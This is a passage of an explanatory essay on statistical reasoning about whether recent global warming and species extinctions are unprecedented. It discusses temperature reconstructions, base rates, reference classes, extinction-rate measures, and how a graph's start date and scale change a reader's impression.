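A researcher can get more windows by letting them overlap. Starting a new 200-year window at every reading gives seven windows, two of which warmed by 1 °C. But those two windows share a century, so the researcher is mostly counting one warm spell twice.

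### Two thousand years of half-centuries

The main count for recent history comes from *Consistent multidecadal variability in global temperature reconstructions and simulations* (2019), by the PAGES 2k Consortium, an international group that collects tree-ring, coral, ice-core and sediment records covering the last 2,000 years. According to the data page of PAGES, the research network it belongs to, the group used 257 records that passed a screening and compared the results with those from all 692 in its database. It estimated global temperatures from the records with seven statistical methods. One averages the records and scales the average to vary as much as thermometer readings do over the years they share. Another adjusts climate-model output towards the records, much as Judd and colleagues did for the deep past.

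The seven methods gave very similar ups and downs from decade to decade, and the largest warming trends lasting 20 years or more all fell in the late twentieth century. *2,000 years of records show it's getting hotter, faster*, an article in The Conversation by one of the researchers, reports that every 51-year period from the 1950s onwards warmed faster than 99% of pre-industrial periods of that length. If the fastest warming were equally likely to fall anywhere in the 2,000 years, the chance of it falling after 1850 would be about 8%. For trends longer than 50 years, the group put the probability that the fastest warming fell after 1850 close to 100%.

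The 99% is weaker evidence than it seems because the 51-year periods overlap. The years before 1850 contain about 1,800 of them, and the fastest 1%, about 18 periods, could all come from one or two warm spells.

Agreement between the seven methods also can't correct an error in the records they all use. *The influence of decision-making in tree ring-based climate reconstructions* describes a double-blind experiment that produced 15 histories of northern summer temperature from the same tree-ring data. Together they show strong warming since the 1980s, but they differ in how widely the temperature swings. This affects a count of fast warmings, because a history with wider swings has faster ones. Anchukaitis and Smerdon (2022) describe a "perennial debate" about whether such reconstructions state their uncertainty correctly, and therefore about how to judge the present trend against them.

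The IPCC relied on this and other work when it stated in its 2021 assessment that the world had warmed faster over the latest half-century than over any other in at least the last 2,000 years. *Summary for Policymakers* (Allan, Arias and colleagues, 2021), the short version of that assessment, gives the statement high confidence, the second-highest of the IPCC's five grades. The underlying chapter originally gave it only medium confidence, but the IPCC later issued a correction raising the grade to match the summary. The right grade is probably near the border between medium and high.

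### What forty empty windows rule out

Two thousand years contain forty separate half-centuries. If natural causes produce a warming like the present one in 5% of half-centuries, or once in a thousand years on average, the chance that none of the forty contains one is 0.95 to the power 40, or about 13%. The table gives the same calculation for other frequencies.

| Share of half-centuries with such a warming | Average gap between them | Chance of seeing none in forty |
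|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5,000 years | 67% |
| 2% | 2,500 years | 45% |
| 5% | 1,000 years | 13% |
| 7.2% | 700 years | 5% |
| 10% | 500 years | 1.5% |

If none of forty past windows contains a comparable change, the usual 95% standard rules out only natural frequencies above about 7%, or one window in fourteen. We therefore cannot conclude from the count alone that the odds against a natural cause are thousands to one, as someone who hears "unprecedented in 2,000 years" may suppose. The limit is higher still if the climate has a long memory, because neighbouring windows then contain less independent information.

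If scientists could check all 234 half-centuries of the Holocene and found no match, the limit would fall from 7% to 1.3%. But most Holocene records are too coarse to check those half-centuries one by one.

Osman, Tierney and colleagues, in *Globally resolved surface temperatures since the Last Glacial Maximum* (2021), combined 539 records of sea-surface temperature with a climate model to estimate global temperature over the past 24,000 years. To reach back that far, they accepted coarser time steps of 200 years. They built 500 versions, each time leaving out a random fifth of the records and checking how well the result predicted them. The world warmed by about 7 °C from the start of the thaw, 17,100 years ago, to pre-industrial times, and the rapid warming was over by about 9,300 years ago.

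The study calculated the rate of warming between neighbouring time steps of the thaw. Temperatures averaged over decades vary more than those averaged over centuries, so it first widened the spread of each estimate by an amount taken from the model. The rate measured by thermometers from 1920 to 2019, 0.98 °C per century, was above the 99th percentile of the calculated rates.

Osman and colleagues drew 10,000 temperatures for each step, but those draws reflect uncertainty in each temperature and don't lengthen the record. The thaw has only about 39 steps, roughly as many as there are half-centuries in the PAGES 2k record. The past rates are also measured over 200 years and the modern one over 100, which makes the modern rate look faster by comparison, since rates tend to fall as the timespan grows. They therefore made a second comparison, using century-long trends in a climate simulation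 of the thaw, scaled up to match the larger warming they had found. The modern rate was again above the 99th percentile.

Both comparisons could still miss a century of fast warming. If the world had warmed by 1 °C in one century during the thaw and then stayed there, neighbouring 200-year averages would differ by less than 1 °C, so the apparent rate would be less than 0.5 °C per century. Dating errors, typically 320 to 770 years, would make the warming look even more gradual. The simulation doesn't smooth out changes in this way, but it can contain only the sudden changes that its model can produce.

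The IPCC was more cautious. Allan, Arias and colleagues, in *Frequently Asked Questions*, give a maximum of about 1.5 °C per thousand years for the thaw, less than a sixth of the modern century's rate. They add that even the best reconstruction of that time is too coarse for direct comparison with a period as short as 150 years. Osman and colleagues published their 24,000-year record later, but its 200-year steps are open to the same objection. The record does make it unlikely that global warming continued at today's speed for several centuries during that time.

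Estimates of how unusual today's warmth is vary more than estimates of how unusual the speed of warming is. Osman and colleagues found that 2010–2019 was more than 0.5 °C above the top of their Holocene range. They report that Kaufman and colleagues' reconstruction puts the same decade at only about the 80th percentile of the middle Holocene, so a fifth of the centuries then may have been as warm. The IPCC has medium confidence that the last decade was warmer than the warm period 6,500 years ago.

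### Measuring the margin

A simple count treats a warming that barely breaks the record the same as one far outside it. In 2014, Shaun Lovejoy, a physicist at McGill University, designed a test that accounts for how far the warming exceeds the record, which he explains in *Climate closure* (Eos, 2015).

Lovejoy plotted the global temperature since 1880 against the warming effect of carbon dioxide. The points lie close to a straight line that rises by 2.33 °C for each doubling of carbon dioxide, with a scatter of about 0.11 °C. Over the whole period, the line rises by about 1 °C. He then used reconstructions of pre-industrial temperature to estimate how much the world warms or cools naturally over 125 years, and found a typical change of 0.2 °C, about a fifth of the rise since 1880.

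On a bell curve, the chance of a natural 1 °C change is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 3 million. But climate extremes are more common than a bell curve predicts, so Lovejoy used curves with fatter tails, which made the change more than 100 times as likely. The chance was still at most 1 in 1,000. He concluded that scientists could reject natural causes with 99.9% confidence and that the debate was over.

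The economist David Friedman, in *Statistical Arguments*, thinks Lovejoy's conclusion is plausible but his derivation is not. Lovejoy calculated the probability of so much warming if only natural causes were at work, but news stories reported the result as the probability that the warming is natural. Friedman illustrates the difference with a coin that comes up heads twice. A fair coin does that a quarter of the time, but it doesn't follow that the coin is 75% likely to have two heads.

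Friedman's other objection is that the data, which by his reading run from 1500 to 1875, would probably miss a natural process that occurs less than once in a thousand years. Those 375 years contain three separate periods of 125 years, and finding no large change in any of them rules out only frequencies above 63% per period. The odds of 1 in 1,000 therefore come almost entirely from the assumed shape of the curve. That shape is a reasonable guide if large changes come from the same processes as small ones, as a run of eight heads comes from the same tossing as a run of four. It is no guide to a separate process that hasn't yet acted. As evidence that one might exist, Friedman cites Greenland, which once warmed by more than 10 °C within 40 years, though he accepts that this was local.

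Friedman adds that industrial emissions were such a process. If someone had run the test in 1880, it would have put the chance of 1 °C of warming over the next 128 years below 1%, yet the warming occurred. A study of the years 1500 to 1875 could not have included the effect of coal burned afterwards.

### What a known cause adds

One of Friedman's readers replied with a calculation that shows how much depends on knowing a possible cause. Suppose a rare natural event that warms the planet happens on average once in 300 years, about as often as it could while still probably being absent from the older data. The chance of one in the last 150 years is about 40%. Suppose also that, before looking at the temperatures, we think there is a two-thirds chance that human emissions warm the climate noticeably. There is then a 20% chance that neither happened, which the observed warming rules out. The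 chance that only the natural event happened is about 13%, so the chance that the warming is wholly natural is 13 out of the remaining 80, or about one in six.

Both starting figures are guesses. The table shows what happens when they change.

| Chance that emissions warm the climate noticeably | Chance of a rare natural event | Resulting chance that the warming is wholly natural |
|---|---|---|
| one-third | 40% | 44% |
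| two-thirds | 40% | 17% |
| 95% | 40% | 2% |
| 95% | 5% | 0.3% |

The temperature record is the same in every row. In the first row, where the case for a human cause is weak, even unprecedented warming leaves the question almost open. The last two rows are more realistic. Physicists can measure in a laboratory how carbon dioxide absorbs heat radiation, so the case for warming from emissions doesn't depend on the temperature record. The second figure should also be low, because a natural event strong enough to warm the planet by 1 °C would have had to go undetected by instruments that track the sun and volcanic haze. Lovejoy notes that the sun's activity has, if anything, fallen over the last fifty years.

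According to the IPCC's summary, the world warmed by about 1.06 °C between 1850–1900 and 2010–2019. Greenhouse gases probably contributed 1.0 to 2.0 °C of warming, and other human influences, mainly reflective particles, up to 0.8 °C of cooling. The sun and volcanoes contributed between −0.1 and +0.1 °C, and internal variability, meaning fluctuations that arise without any outside push, between −0.2 and +0.2 °C. The best estimate of the total human contribution is 1.07 °C, or practically all of the warming.

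The 2,000-year record also provides a check on climate models. Estimates of internal variability rely on these models, and a sceptic can object that they may vary too little. The PAGES 2k researchers compared their reconstructions with 23 simulations and found that the models produced about the right amount of natural variation. They also traced most of the pre-industrial swings from decade to decade to large volcanic eruptions, which cool the planet temporarily. Some of the fastest natural warmings were therefore recoveries from an eruption. The present warming can't be such a recovery, since volcanoes and the sun together account for at most a tenth of a degree of it.

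In *Climate closure (?)* (2015), Judith Curry, a climate scientist who often criticises the IPCC, objected that Lovejoy had tested the wrong period. At the time, the IPCC attributed the warming since 1950 to people, while Lovejoy tested the warming since 1880. Her objection matters less now that the IPCC's estimate covers all the warming since the late nineteenth century. But it also shows a limit of the test, which rejects only the idea that all the warming was natural. By Lovejoy's own figures, a natural contribution of 0.2 °C over such a period would be ordinary.

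So the rarity of the warming and the measured cause support each other. In McGill University's announcement of the 2014 study, Lovejoy says that rejecting one explanation doesn't usually prove another, but that here it makes the other much more credible. The cause also limits what the base rate can predict. Forty half-centuries without such a warming are a poor guide to the next half-century while emissions continue.

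### The reference class problem

The count so far has used only the last 2,000 years of the Earth's much longer past, and a different period would give a different base rate. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Alan Hájek explains in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that we can classify one event in several ways, and its probability can change with the classification. An insurer faces this problem when estimating the risk of death for a forty-year-old who smokes and runs marathons, because smokers and marathon runners die at different rates.

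Hájek argues that the reference class problem, which people usually associate with defining probability as a frequency, also affects the other main accounts of probability, including the one that treats it as a degree of belief. A calculation like the one by Friedman's reader therefore doesn't avoid the problem. Its figure of once in 300 years already depends on the assumption that the last few centuries are the right ones to look at.

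For the climate, the choice of class can turn a common event into one that never happens.

| Past chosen | Warming of 5 °C within 10,000 years | Fifty years of warming as fast as since 1970 |
|---|---|---|
| Last 485 million years | records too coarse to count | records too coarse to count |
| Ice-age cycles of the last million years | about 10 windows in 100 | records too coarse to count |
| Holocene | none, but only one window | none in 40 windows (last 2,000 years) |
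| Large carbon releases | the PETM, on most datings | records too coarse to count |

A warming of 5 °C within 10,000 years is routine over the timescale of the ice ages, because each ice age ended with one. The Holocene has had no such warming, but it has lasted barely longer than 10,000 years. If we count regional warmings as well as global ones, even today's rate looks ordinary next to Greenland's past bursts of rapid warming.

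Past carbon releases form a reference class chosen by cause rather than by observed rate of warming. Vince Cooper tells MIT that where the records are too blurred to show fast warmings directly, scientists can ask what natural process could have caused one, and how quickly. Slow changes in the Earth's orbit can't, but a huge release of carbon dioxide might, which leads scientists to the PETM. Large warming is normal in this class, but the class is biased because geologists notice a carbon release more easily if it was large and long. The smaller release before the PETM, for example, left no trace in deep-sea mud.

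### Choosing a class

Hans Reichenbach, the philosopher who gave the reference class problem its modern form, advised people to use the narrowest class for which they have reliable statistics. But a narrower class has fewer members. The class of warmings caused by an industrial species burning coal fits the present case perfectly but has no other members, so it can't supply a base rate.

A reference class is useless for counting events that its records could not have shown. The deep past therefore can't be used to count half-centuries of rapid change, even though it covers hundreds of millions of years.

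The past cases in a base rate should also resemble the present one in whatever drives the result, such as the cause of the warming or the state of the world when it began. John Halstead's start date of 145 million years ago therefore depends on the theory that the earlier world was more fragile. Without that theory, the date would look like a way of removing the worst case, the Permian-Triassic extinction.

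Which past to use depends on the question. The last 2,000 years are the best comparison for judging whether the recent warming could be chance, because the continents, ice sheets and orbit were nearly the same as now and the records are detailed enough to show rapid change within 50 years. Past carbon releases are few and poorly dated, but they are better for finding out what a large addition of carbon does over thousands of years.

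The analyst should choose the reference class before looking at the answer. Otherwise surprising events are easy to find, as Friedman shows. He counts 260 countries, cities and regions prominent enough to make the news, 16 periods (12 months and four seasons), and four kinds of extreme (hot, cold, wet and dry). This gives 16,640 chances a year for a record, so more than 300 once-in-fifty-year events should occur every year even in a steady climate. The objection applies much less to the global average temperature, which is one series and the obvious one to look at. But a list of broken records from around the world is weak evidence of change unless someone compares their number with the number expected in a steady climate, or compares hot records with cold ones.

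### Disasters that leave nobody to count them

We can only observe a past that life survived, and a made-up example shows how much this selection effect could distort a count of disasters. Suppose life exists on a thousand planets and a disaster strikes half of them. Life recovers enough to produce historians on only a tenth of the stricken planets, while all the others produce them. Historians then exist on 550 planets, 50 of which have the disaster in their past. The base rate in their records is 9%, although the disaster struck half the planets. Philosophers call this missing part of the record an anthropic shadow.

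Researchers disagree about whether to correct for the fact that some disasters leave no historians to record them. Suppose there are 1,000 safe planets and 1,000 dangerous ones, and that disaster strikes 500 of the dangerous ones, leaving historians on only 50 of those. A historian who finds no past disaster could be on any of the 1,000 safe planets or the 500 dangerous ones that escaped. If the historian is equally likely to be on any of these, safety is twice as likely as danger, which is also what the record would suggest without any correction. Those who want a correction compare historians only with others on the same kind of planet. All historians on safe planets find a clean record, but so do 91% of those on dangerous planets (500 of 550), so a clean record hardly favours safety. The two sides disagree about whether the existence of historians on a planet is itself evidence that the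 planet is safe.

This correction doesn't change the count of half-centuries. Warming of about 1 °C in fifty years would not have wiped out Roman or medieval farmers, so if it had happened, their descendants could have found it in tree rings. The correction matters only for changes severe enough to have ended our line of ancestors, so it affects claims drawn from the whole history of life, such as the claim that no hot period has ever set off runaway warming.

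## Species loss: a high rate and a small total so far

The claim that people are causing a sixth mass extinction also compares the present with the whole history of animal life. The current rate of species loss supports the claim, but the total lost so far does not. Extinction is ordinary, since about 99% of the species that ever lived have died out, and new species have usually replaced them. In a mass extinction, species die out so much faster than new ones appear that, by a common definition, more than three-quarters are lost within about two million years.

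The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) keeps the main global list of species at risk. Wiens and Saban (2025), in *Recent extinctions of plant and animal genera are rare, localized, and decelerated*, found that 989 of the 163,022 species assessed by the IUCN were listed as extinct. That is 0.6% in about 500 years, far below the three-quarters lost in a mass extinction but many times more than the fossil record would lead us to expect in that time.

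### Extinctions per million species-years

Biologists usually measure extinction rates in extinctions per million species-years, or E/MSY. One species existing for one year is one species-year, so a hundred species add up to 10,000 species-years in a century. At a rate of 1 E/MSY, one species in a million dies out each year.

*Has the Earth's sixth mass extinction already arrived?* (Barnosky, Matzke and colleagues, 2011) counts 80 extinctions in 500 years among 5,570 mammal species. That is 80 extinctions in about 2.8 million species-years (5,570 × 500), or about 29 extinctions per million species-years (E/MSY). The paper's fossil-based estimate of the long-term average for mammals is 1.8 E/MSY. At that rate, about five species would have died out in 500 years.

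Comparing recorded with expected extinctions can mislead if the two numbers cover different groups of species. The blog The NESS (2022) describes an argument that extinction is not unusually fast today because a normal rate of 1 E/MSY should produce about 870 extinctions a century, and people recorded only about 500 animal extinctions in the last one. But 870 is the number expected among 8.7 million species, most of them unnamed, while the 500 can include only species that someone has described and later looked for. Among the 163,022 species that the IUCN has assessed, the same normal rate predicts about 80 extinctions in 500 years, a twelfth of the 989 listed. If the normal rate is 0.1 E/MSY, as a 2015 estimate suggests, the list contains about 120 times as many extinctions as expected.

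A short interval can make even a steady extinction rate look alarming. At 1.8 E/MSY, mammals lose about one species a century. Measured one year at a time, the rate is zero in 99 years out of a hundred and 180 E/MSY in the remaining year. That year looks like a hundredfold jump, although the underlying rate hasn't changed. Extinction rates jump over short intervals because species die out one at a time and often in bursts, not because of the reversals of direction that explain the effect for temperature.

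The mammal record shows this effect. Over intervals shorter than a thousand years, the most common rate is zero. Barnosky and colleagues find that the highest rate in the last thousand years is about 24 E/MSY when measured over the whole thousand years, and 693 when measured over single years. A rate of 693 means about four species died out in the same year.

### Five hundred years against a million

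To make a fairer comparison, Barnosky and colleagues calculated mammal extinction rates over intervals ranging from one year to 25 million years, and estimated the normal range of rates for each length. Most of the recent rates are above that range. Even the wave of extinctions that killed many large animals near the end of the last ice age reached only about 9 E/MSY. But the researchers had no usable data for intervals between about 50,000 and a million years, because nobody can date extinctions of that age precisely enough. The normal range for short intervals is therefore uncertain.

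Their other test doesn't need precise dates. A million years contains 2,000 intervals of 500 years. If mammals died out only in bursts as severe as the last 500 years, at most 6.3% of the intervals, or 126, could have contained a burst without raising the million-year average above 1.8 E/MSY. That is because 1.8 is about 6.3% of 29, the rate for the last 500 years. A lower published estimate of the long-term average, 0.4, reduces the limit to 28. Some species surely died out between bursts, so the true number must be smaller. The test gives an upper limit on how common such intervals were, although no one can examine them individually.

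The weakness of this comparison is that the fossil record misses many of the kinds of species that have died out recently. Small islands have lost many species but rarely have the lasting sediment deposits that preserve bones. Hatfield, Allen and colleagues, in *The greatest extinction event in 66 million years?*, cite an estimate that a fossil record of our own time would understate the extinction rate of four-limbed animals by 66 to 98%. If the same range held for mammals, a rate of 29 E/MSY would appear as roughly 0.6 to 10, which includes the fossil average of 1.8. Barnosky and colleagues tried to allow for this by excluding bats and species confined to very small areas, and still judged modern rates to be higher than the fossil record would lead us to expect.

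Whether species are dying out faster now than in the great extinctions depends on how long those extinctions took. Barnosky and colleagues use an estimate that about 80% of species disappeared at the end of the Triassic, 200 million years ago. Marshall, Reddin and Dunhill (2023) point out in *Forty years later* that the last stage of the Triassic may have lasted 7 million years, but that the crisis in which the sea lost its oxygen seems to have lasted only 50,000. The loss works out to about 0.1 E/MSY over 7 million years, 16 over 50,000 years, and 1,600 over 500 years. The present rate for mammals, 29, is higher than the first two figures and lower than the third, and geologists know only roughly how long the extinction took.

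Marshall and colleagues think that today's species losses may be the second fastest in half a billion years, after those that followed the asteroid impact 66 million years ago. They also say the rock record is too coarse to rank the present reliably against past events, so "second fastest" is an informed guess.

### How small the total is

The 80 extinct mammals make up 1.4% of mammal species. The total would have to be more than fifty times larger to reach three-quarters.

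The 75% threshold is open to question. Marshall and colleagues explain that palaeontologists identified the five great extinctions because these stood out from neighbouring periods, and only afterwards noticed that each had apparently killed at least 75% of species. Researchers can seldom tell fossil species apart reliably, so they count genera and estimate the number of species from those counts. A more careful estimate puts the largest extinction, the Permian-Triassic, at 81% and the other four below 75%.

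The percentage of species lost also has to be judged against the time the loss took. At ordinary rates of extinction, about 90% of the species alive at any moment will be gone after 7.4 million years. This does not count as a mass extinction, because the loss is slow and new species appear in the meantime.

The present total grows if we count from an earlier date. Hatfield and colleagues start about 130,000 years ago, when human influence on other large animals began to grow. Since then, about 11% of mammal genera and 12% of bird species have died out. Many of the birds lived on islands and disappeared after people and rats arrived. From this longer count, they conclude that the present episode is still far smaller than the extinction that ended the age of the dinosaurs but has probably surpassed most extinction events since. The main possible exception is the extinction during a period of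 cooling about 34 million years ago.

### How long until three-quarters?

Barnosky and colleagues also calculated how long it would take to lose 75% of species if those now threatened died out and losses then continued at the same pace. The IUCN classes threatened species as critically endangered, endangered or vulnerable.

| Which species die out first, and how soon | Amphibians | Mammals | Birds |
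|---|---|---|---|
| All threatened species, within 100 years | 242 years | 334 years | 537 years |
| Only the critically endangered, within 100 years | 890 years | 1,519 years | 2,265 years |
| All threatened species, within 500 years | 1,209 years | 1,672 years | 2,683 years |
| Only the critically endangered, within 500 years | 4,452 years | 7,593 years | 11,326 years |

About 14% of bird species are threatened or already extinct. If that same number of species disappeared every century, 75% would be gone after about 540 years. If each century instead removed 14% of the remaining species, it would take about 920 years.

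The most alarming figures, in the first row, also depend on the assumption that every threatened species will die out within a century. Under the IUCN's rough guide, a species qualifies as vulnerable if it has at least a 10% chance of extinction within a century. Barnosky and colleagues say they don't consider all these species doomed.

The larger difficulty comes after the first century, when no species on today's threatened list would be left. For losses to continue at the same pace, species now safe would have to become threatened just as quickly. Hatfield and colleagues think this would probably take new kinds of threat or a chain of collapses in which one loss causes others. They found no projection based on known threats that reaches 75%. One analysis they cite combined many published estimates of the risk from climate change and predicted the loss of 8.5% of species at 3 °C of warming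 and 16% at 4.3 °C.

If mammals instead kept losing species at the recorded rate of 1.4% every 500 years, they would take about 26,000 years to lose 75% of them. That is half as long as the crisis at the end of the Triassic, and the loss would look like a sudden mass extinction in the rock record.

### The dispute over the last five centuries

The best-known proponents of the sixth-extinction thesis expect losses to speed up. Ceballos, Ehrlich and Raven (2020), in *Vertebrates on the brink as indicators of biological annihilation*, write that the extinction's acceleration is certain because human numbers and consumption are still growing fast. In 2023, Ceballos and Ehrlich argued that whole genera of land vertebrates were disappearing at a rapidly accelerating rate, and that this threatened civilisation.

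Wiens and Saban counted extinct genera across every group of organisms on the IUCN's list and found 102, or 0.45% of the 22,760 genera with at least one assessed species. More than half were birds or mammals, yet less than 2% of bird and mammal genera had disappeared. Ceballos and Ehrlich had counted extinctions by century, but when Wiens and Saban counted by decade, they found the most in the 1870s, 1890s and 1900s. The rate has since fallen, while the human population has more than quadrupled, so population growth doesn't by itself make extinctions accelerate. Wiens and Saban later reported a similar slowdown in a broader study (Stolte 2025, *Extinction rates have slowed across many plant and animal groups, study shows*).

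The decline could be partly an illusion, because biologists often wait years before declaring a species extinct. Wiens and Saban doubt that this explains a decline lasting more than a century. They also looked at 37 genera that the IUCN lists as possibly extinct. Those disappeared fastest in the 1960s, but when they were added to the total, the peak stayed around 1900.

Any forecast depends on why extinctions slowed. One possible reason is that conservation has worked, especially for birds and mammals, in which case keeping the rate low depends on continued effort. Another is that the most vulnerable genera died out first. About 76% of the extinct genera lived only on islands, which hold roughly a fifth of plant and animal species. Invasive species caused most of the island extinctions, whereas the greatest threat to endangered species now is habitat loss. Rats cause fewer extinctions on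 an island once they have eaten its last flightless birds, but we can infer little from this about the prospects of beetles in a forest that people are still clearing.

Robert Cowie, a biologist at the University of Hawaii, and two colleagues argue that Wiens and Saban, in an earlier article, should have divided extinctions by the number of species assessed rather than by all known species. Dividing the 989 extinctions by the 1.9 million named species gives 0.05%, and at that pace it would take about 700,000 years to lose 75%. Dividing by the species assessed gives 0.6% and about 60,000 years. The smaller percentage is surely too low, because it counts every unassessed species as alive. The larger may be too high, because assessors often start with species that seem to be in trouble. For 32 insect genera, for example, the only species on the IUCN's list is extinct, although others in the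 genus are alive. Neither figure includes species that died out before anyone described them.

Cowie also objects that playing down the extinction "gives support to those who would happily allow it to happen" (quoted in The Spectator Australia, 2025). John Wiens answers in Science News' *A sixth mass extinction?* that scientists who overstate the danger will lose credibility. Neither point is evidence of how many species have died out.

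Ceballos calls the disagreement a matter of semantics, and he and Ehrlich told Science News that falling populations matter more than whether the last individual of a species is alive. Mongabay's *A slowdown, not salvation* (2025) also stresses that ecosystems keep deteriorating as animals become scarcer, even while extinctions slow. This is a serious reply, because a count of extinctions leaves out a species that has lost nine-tenths of its numbers. Hatfield and colleagues note that very rare species seldom leave fossils, so far-future palaeontologists might see a mass extinction where many species had only become scarce. Some of the species that seem to die out in our own fossil record may also have only become rare. But the reply replaces the original claim about species and genera dying out with a different one that needs its own evidence.

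### A question without a straightforward answer

Bocchi, Bokulich and colleagues, a group of philosophers of science, had already doubted that anyone could settle whether a sixth mass extinction is under way. In *Are We in a Sixth Mass Extinction?*, they argue that scientists lack an agreed definition of a mass extinction, are unsure how many species exist now or existed in the past, and cannot directly compare present and past data. Watkins, one of the group, adds that size or cause would be a safer criterion than speed, because an event could be fast enough to qualify when measured over one timespan but not over another.

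A genus with five species survives in the fossil record until all five are gone, so many species can disappear while most genera survive. Alisa Bokulich, another of the philosophers, says in IFLScience's *Are we in a sixth mass extinction right now?* that a mass extinction today should be destroying hundreds of genera, but we know of hardly any that have been lost. The later count of 102 extinct genera is higher than her remark suggests, but 79 of them had only one species.

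The philosophers also think the phrase "sixth extinction" is now more likely to mislead than to inform, though they accept that the environmental crisis is urgent and that talk of a sixth extinction drew public attention to it. Marshall and colleagues would keep the comparison but change the name to the "incipient" mass extinction.

### When a recent rate can be projected

Marshall and colleagues compare present species loss with the attack on the World Trade Center in 2001. The attack's death rate per hour rivalled those of many of the worst battles in history, but its total was small compared with those of wars and plagues. If the killing had continued at that rate for months, the total would have been enormous.

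Nobody made that projection for the attack, because its cause ended the same day. Anyone who projects a rate assumes that its cause will continue and will still have something to act on. Extending the warming trend by thirty years is reasonable because people are still emitting carbon dioxide and the gas already in the air stays there. Extending the extinctions of the last 500 years is much harder to justify. There are enough of them to measure a rate, but many happened because hunters, cats and rats reached islands for the first time, which cannot happen again on the same islands. The next century's losses could be lower than this record suggests, if conservation succeeds, or far higher, if habitat loss and warming do to the mainland what invasive species did to islands.

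The list of threatened species is a better guide to the next hundred years because it reflects the dangers species face now. For later periods, the figures in the table show what would happen if losses never slowed, but they are not evidence that this will happen.

Species losses so far therefore don't amount to a mass extinction, but the total is a poor measure of danger. Extinction is permanent and new species typically take hundreds of thousands of years to evolve, so waiting for the total to become large would leave no way to reverse it. Much of the harm would also come well before losses reached 75%. Wiens, the leading critic of the "mass extinction" label, told Science News that climate change alone will probably destroy 30 or 40% of species within a century, about twice what the combined estimates predict for 4.3 °C of warming. If he is right, the losses would be devastating but still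 far short of a sixth mass extinction.

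## How the starting point and the graph change the verdict

Mammals have lost 1.4% of their species in the last 500 years, but about 11% of their genera in the last 130,000, so the starting date can change the impression more than the count does. Whoever draws a graph also chooses where it starts, how many years it covers, and whether each point stands for one year or several centuries. A reader who sees only the finished graph may not notice these choices.

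### One record, four graphs

An invented 2,000-year temperature record makes the effect easy to calculate. The temperature stays level for the first 1,850 years and then rises by 0.01 °C a year for the last 150, or 1.5 °C in total. One year, ten years before the end, is 0.3 °C above this trend, as might happen in an El Niño.

| What the graph covers | What a reader sees |
|---|---|
| Last 150 years, one point per year | a steady climb of 1.5 °C |
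| Last 10 years, one point per year | a hot year, a drop, and a slow recovery that never reaches the starting level |
| All 2,000 years, one point per year | a long flat line with a spike at the right-hand edge |
| All 2,000 years, one point per 500 years | four points, the last only 0.2 °C above the others |

All four graphs are accurate. The spike and the steady climb show the same 150 years, which take up only 7.5% of the longer graph's width. The spike almost disappears in the last graph because each point averages 500 years, and there was no warming in 350 of the final 500 years.

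The vertical scale matters too. Judd and colleagues' temperature curve runs from 11 to 36 °C. On an axis covering that range, a rise of 1.5 °C would take up 6% of the height.

### Moving the start

A reader can test a claim about a trend by moving the starting date a little in each direction and checking whether the verdict changes. The table gives the slope of the best-fitting straight line from each starting year to the end of the invented record.

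| Start of the line | Trend (°C per decade) |
|---|---|
| 30 years before the end | 0.11 |
| 20 years before the end | 0.10 |
| 15 years before the end | 0.08 |
| 11 years before the end | 0.01 |
| 10 years before the end (the hot year) | −0.04 |
| 9 years before the end | 0.10 |

The true rate is 0.10 °C per decade throughout. Someone who starts the line in the hot year can report a slight cooling, but starting it a year later gives the full rate of warming. If the hot year had been 0.3 °C too cold instead of too hot, a line starting there would have shown 0.24 °C per decade, more than twice the true rate.

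The end date of the trend line needs the same test, especially after a record El Niño. The size of the shift should suit the period the claim covers, such as a few years for a single decade and centuries for the Holocene. Passing the test doesn't show that a trend is real, because a short record can mislead from every nearby starting date. Anyone who searched for the most striking date also has to meet a stricter statistical threshold.

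*Blind study fails to support climate change deniers* (2016) gives a real case in which the verdict depends on the month chosen. The claim that the amount of ice in 2009 had returned to and passed its 1989 level is true for April but false for every other month.

The example comes from a test by the psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky and three colleagues, described in *Economists and statisticians reject contrarian claims about the climate* (Shaping Tomorrow's World). They collected typical claims about climate data from people who reject the scientific consensus, then relabelled the data and reworded the claims to make them seem to be about an invented economy or population. Economists and statisticians judged the claims without knowing that the subject was climate.

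For each of the six scenarios, the researchers also translated the mainstream reading of the data into the same terms, such as "almost all of the rural regions of the country are losing population". According to Skeptical Science's *Climate denial arguments fail a blind test*, the experts rated the mainstream statement more correct every time and found most of the contrarian claims incorrect or misleading.

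This is good evidence that the claims are flawed in themselves, since the judges had no political reason to dislike them. But the researchers chose only claims from one side, so the test doesn't show whether exaggerated claims about warming would have done better.

### The upturn of 2013

The best-known dispute about comparing recent data with averages over centuries concerns a curve that Shaun Marcott and three colleagues published in 2013. They combined 73 natural records into the first estimate of global temperature for the whole Holocene. The curve falls gradually by about 0.7 °C over 5,000 years, then rises sharply in the twentieth century.

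Stephen McIntyre, a critic of such reconstructions, could not find the upturn in the underlying records. His Climate Audit blog post *Marcott Mystery #1* (2013) examines the 31 records based on alkenones, plankton molecules whose makeup depends on water temperature. In the published reconstruction, these records together warm by 1.4 °C between 1920 and 1940, but the five cores with values for both dates cooled by an average of 0.002 °C.

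An average can jump like this when a record ends. Suppose four cores are at 0.2 °C and a fifth is at −1.8 °C, so the average is −0.2 °C. If the cold core has no data after 1920, the average rises to 0.2 °C although no core has warmed. McIntyre found one such cold core, but he calculated that its loss explained only 0.36 °C of the jump. According to Skeptical Science, the blogger Tamino also attributed most of the upturn in the global curve to records that dropped out, though he thought a smaller rise was real.

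Marcott, Shakun and colleagues (2013), in *Response by Marcott et al*, accept that the twentieth-century part of their curve is "not statistically robust", and explain that none of their conclusions depends on it. McIntyre objected that the original paper had not made this clear. His objection was justified, because the relevant sentence in the paper describes only the difference between two versions of the curve as "probably not robust".

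So the upturn was mostly an artefact, but thermometers show that the world did warm in the twentieth century. Marcott and colleagues used thermometer readings for their main comparison and concluded that the decade from 1900 to 1909 was colder than about 95% of the Holocene, and that 2000 to 2009 was warmer than about 75% of it.

That comparison sets single decades beside a very smooth curve. Marcott and colleagues found that their method removes all variation over periods shorter than 300 years and half of the variation over periods of 1,000 years. They say they allowed for this loss when estimating the Holocene's range. Their results also place about 1900 near the coldest point of the Holocene. Measuring from then makes the warming look larger than it would from an average Holocene century, but doesn't change how fast it is happening.

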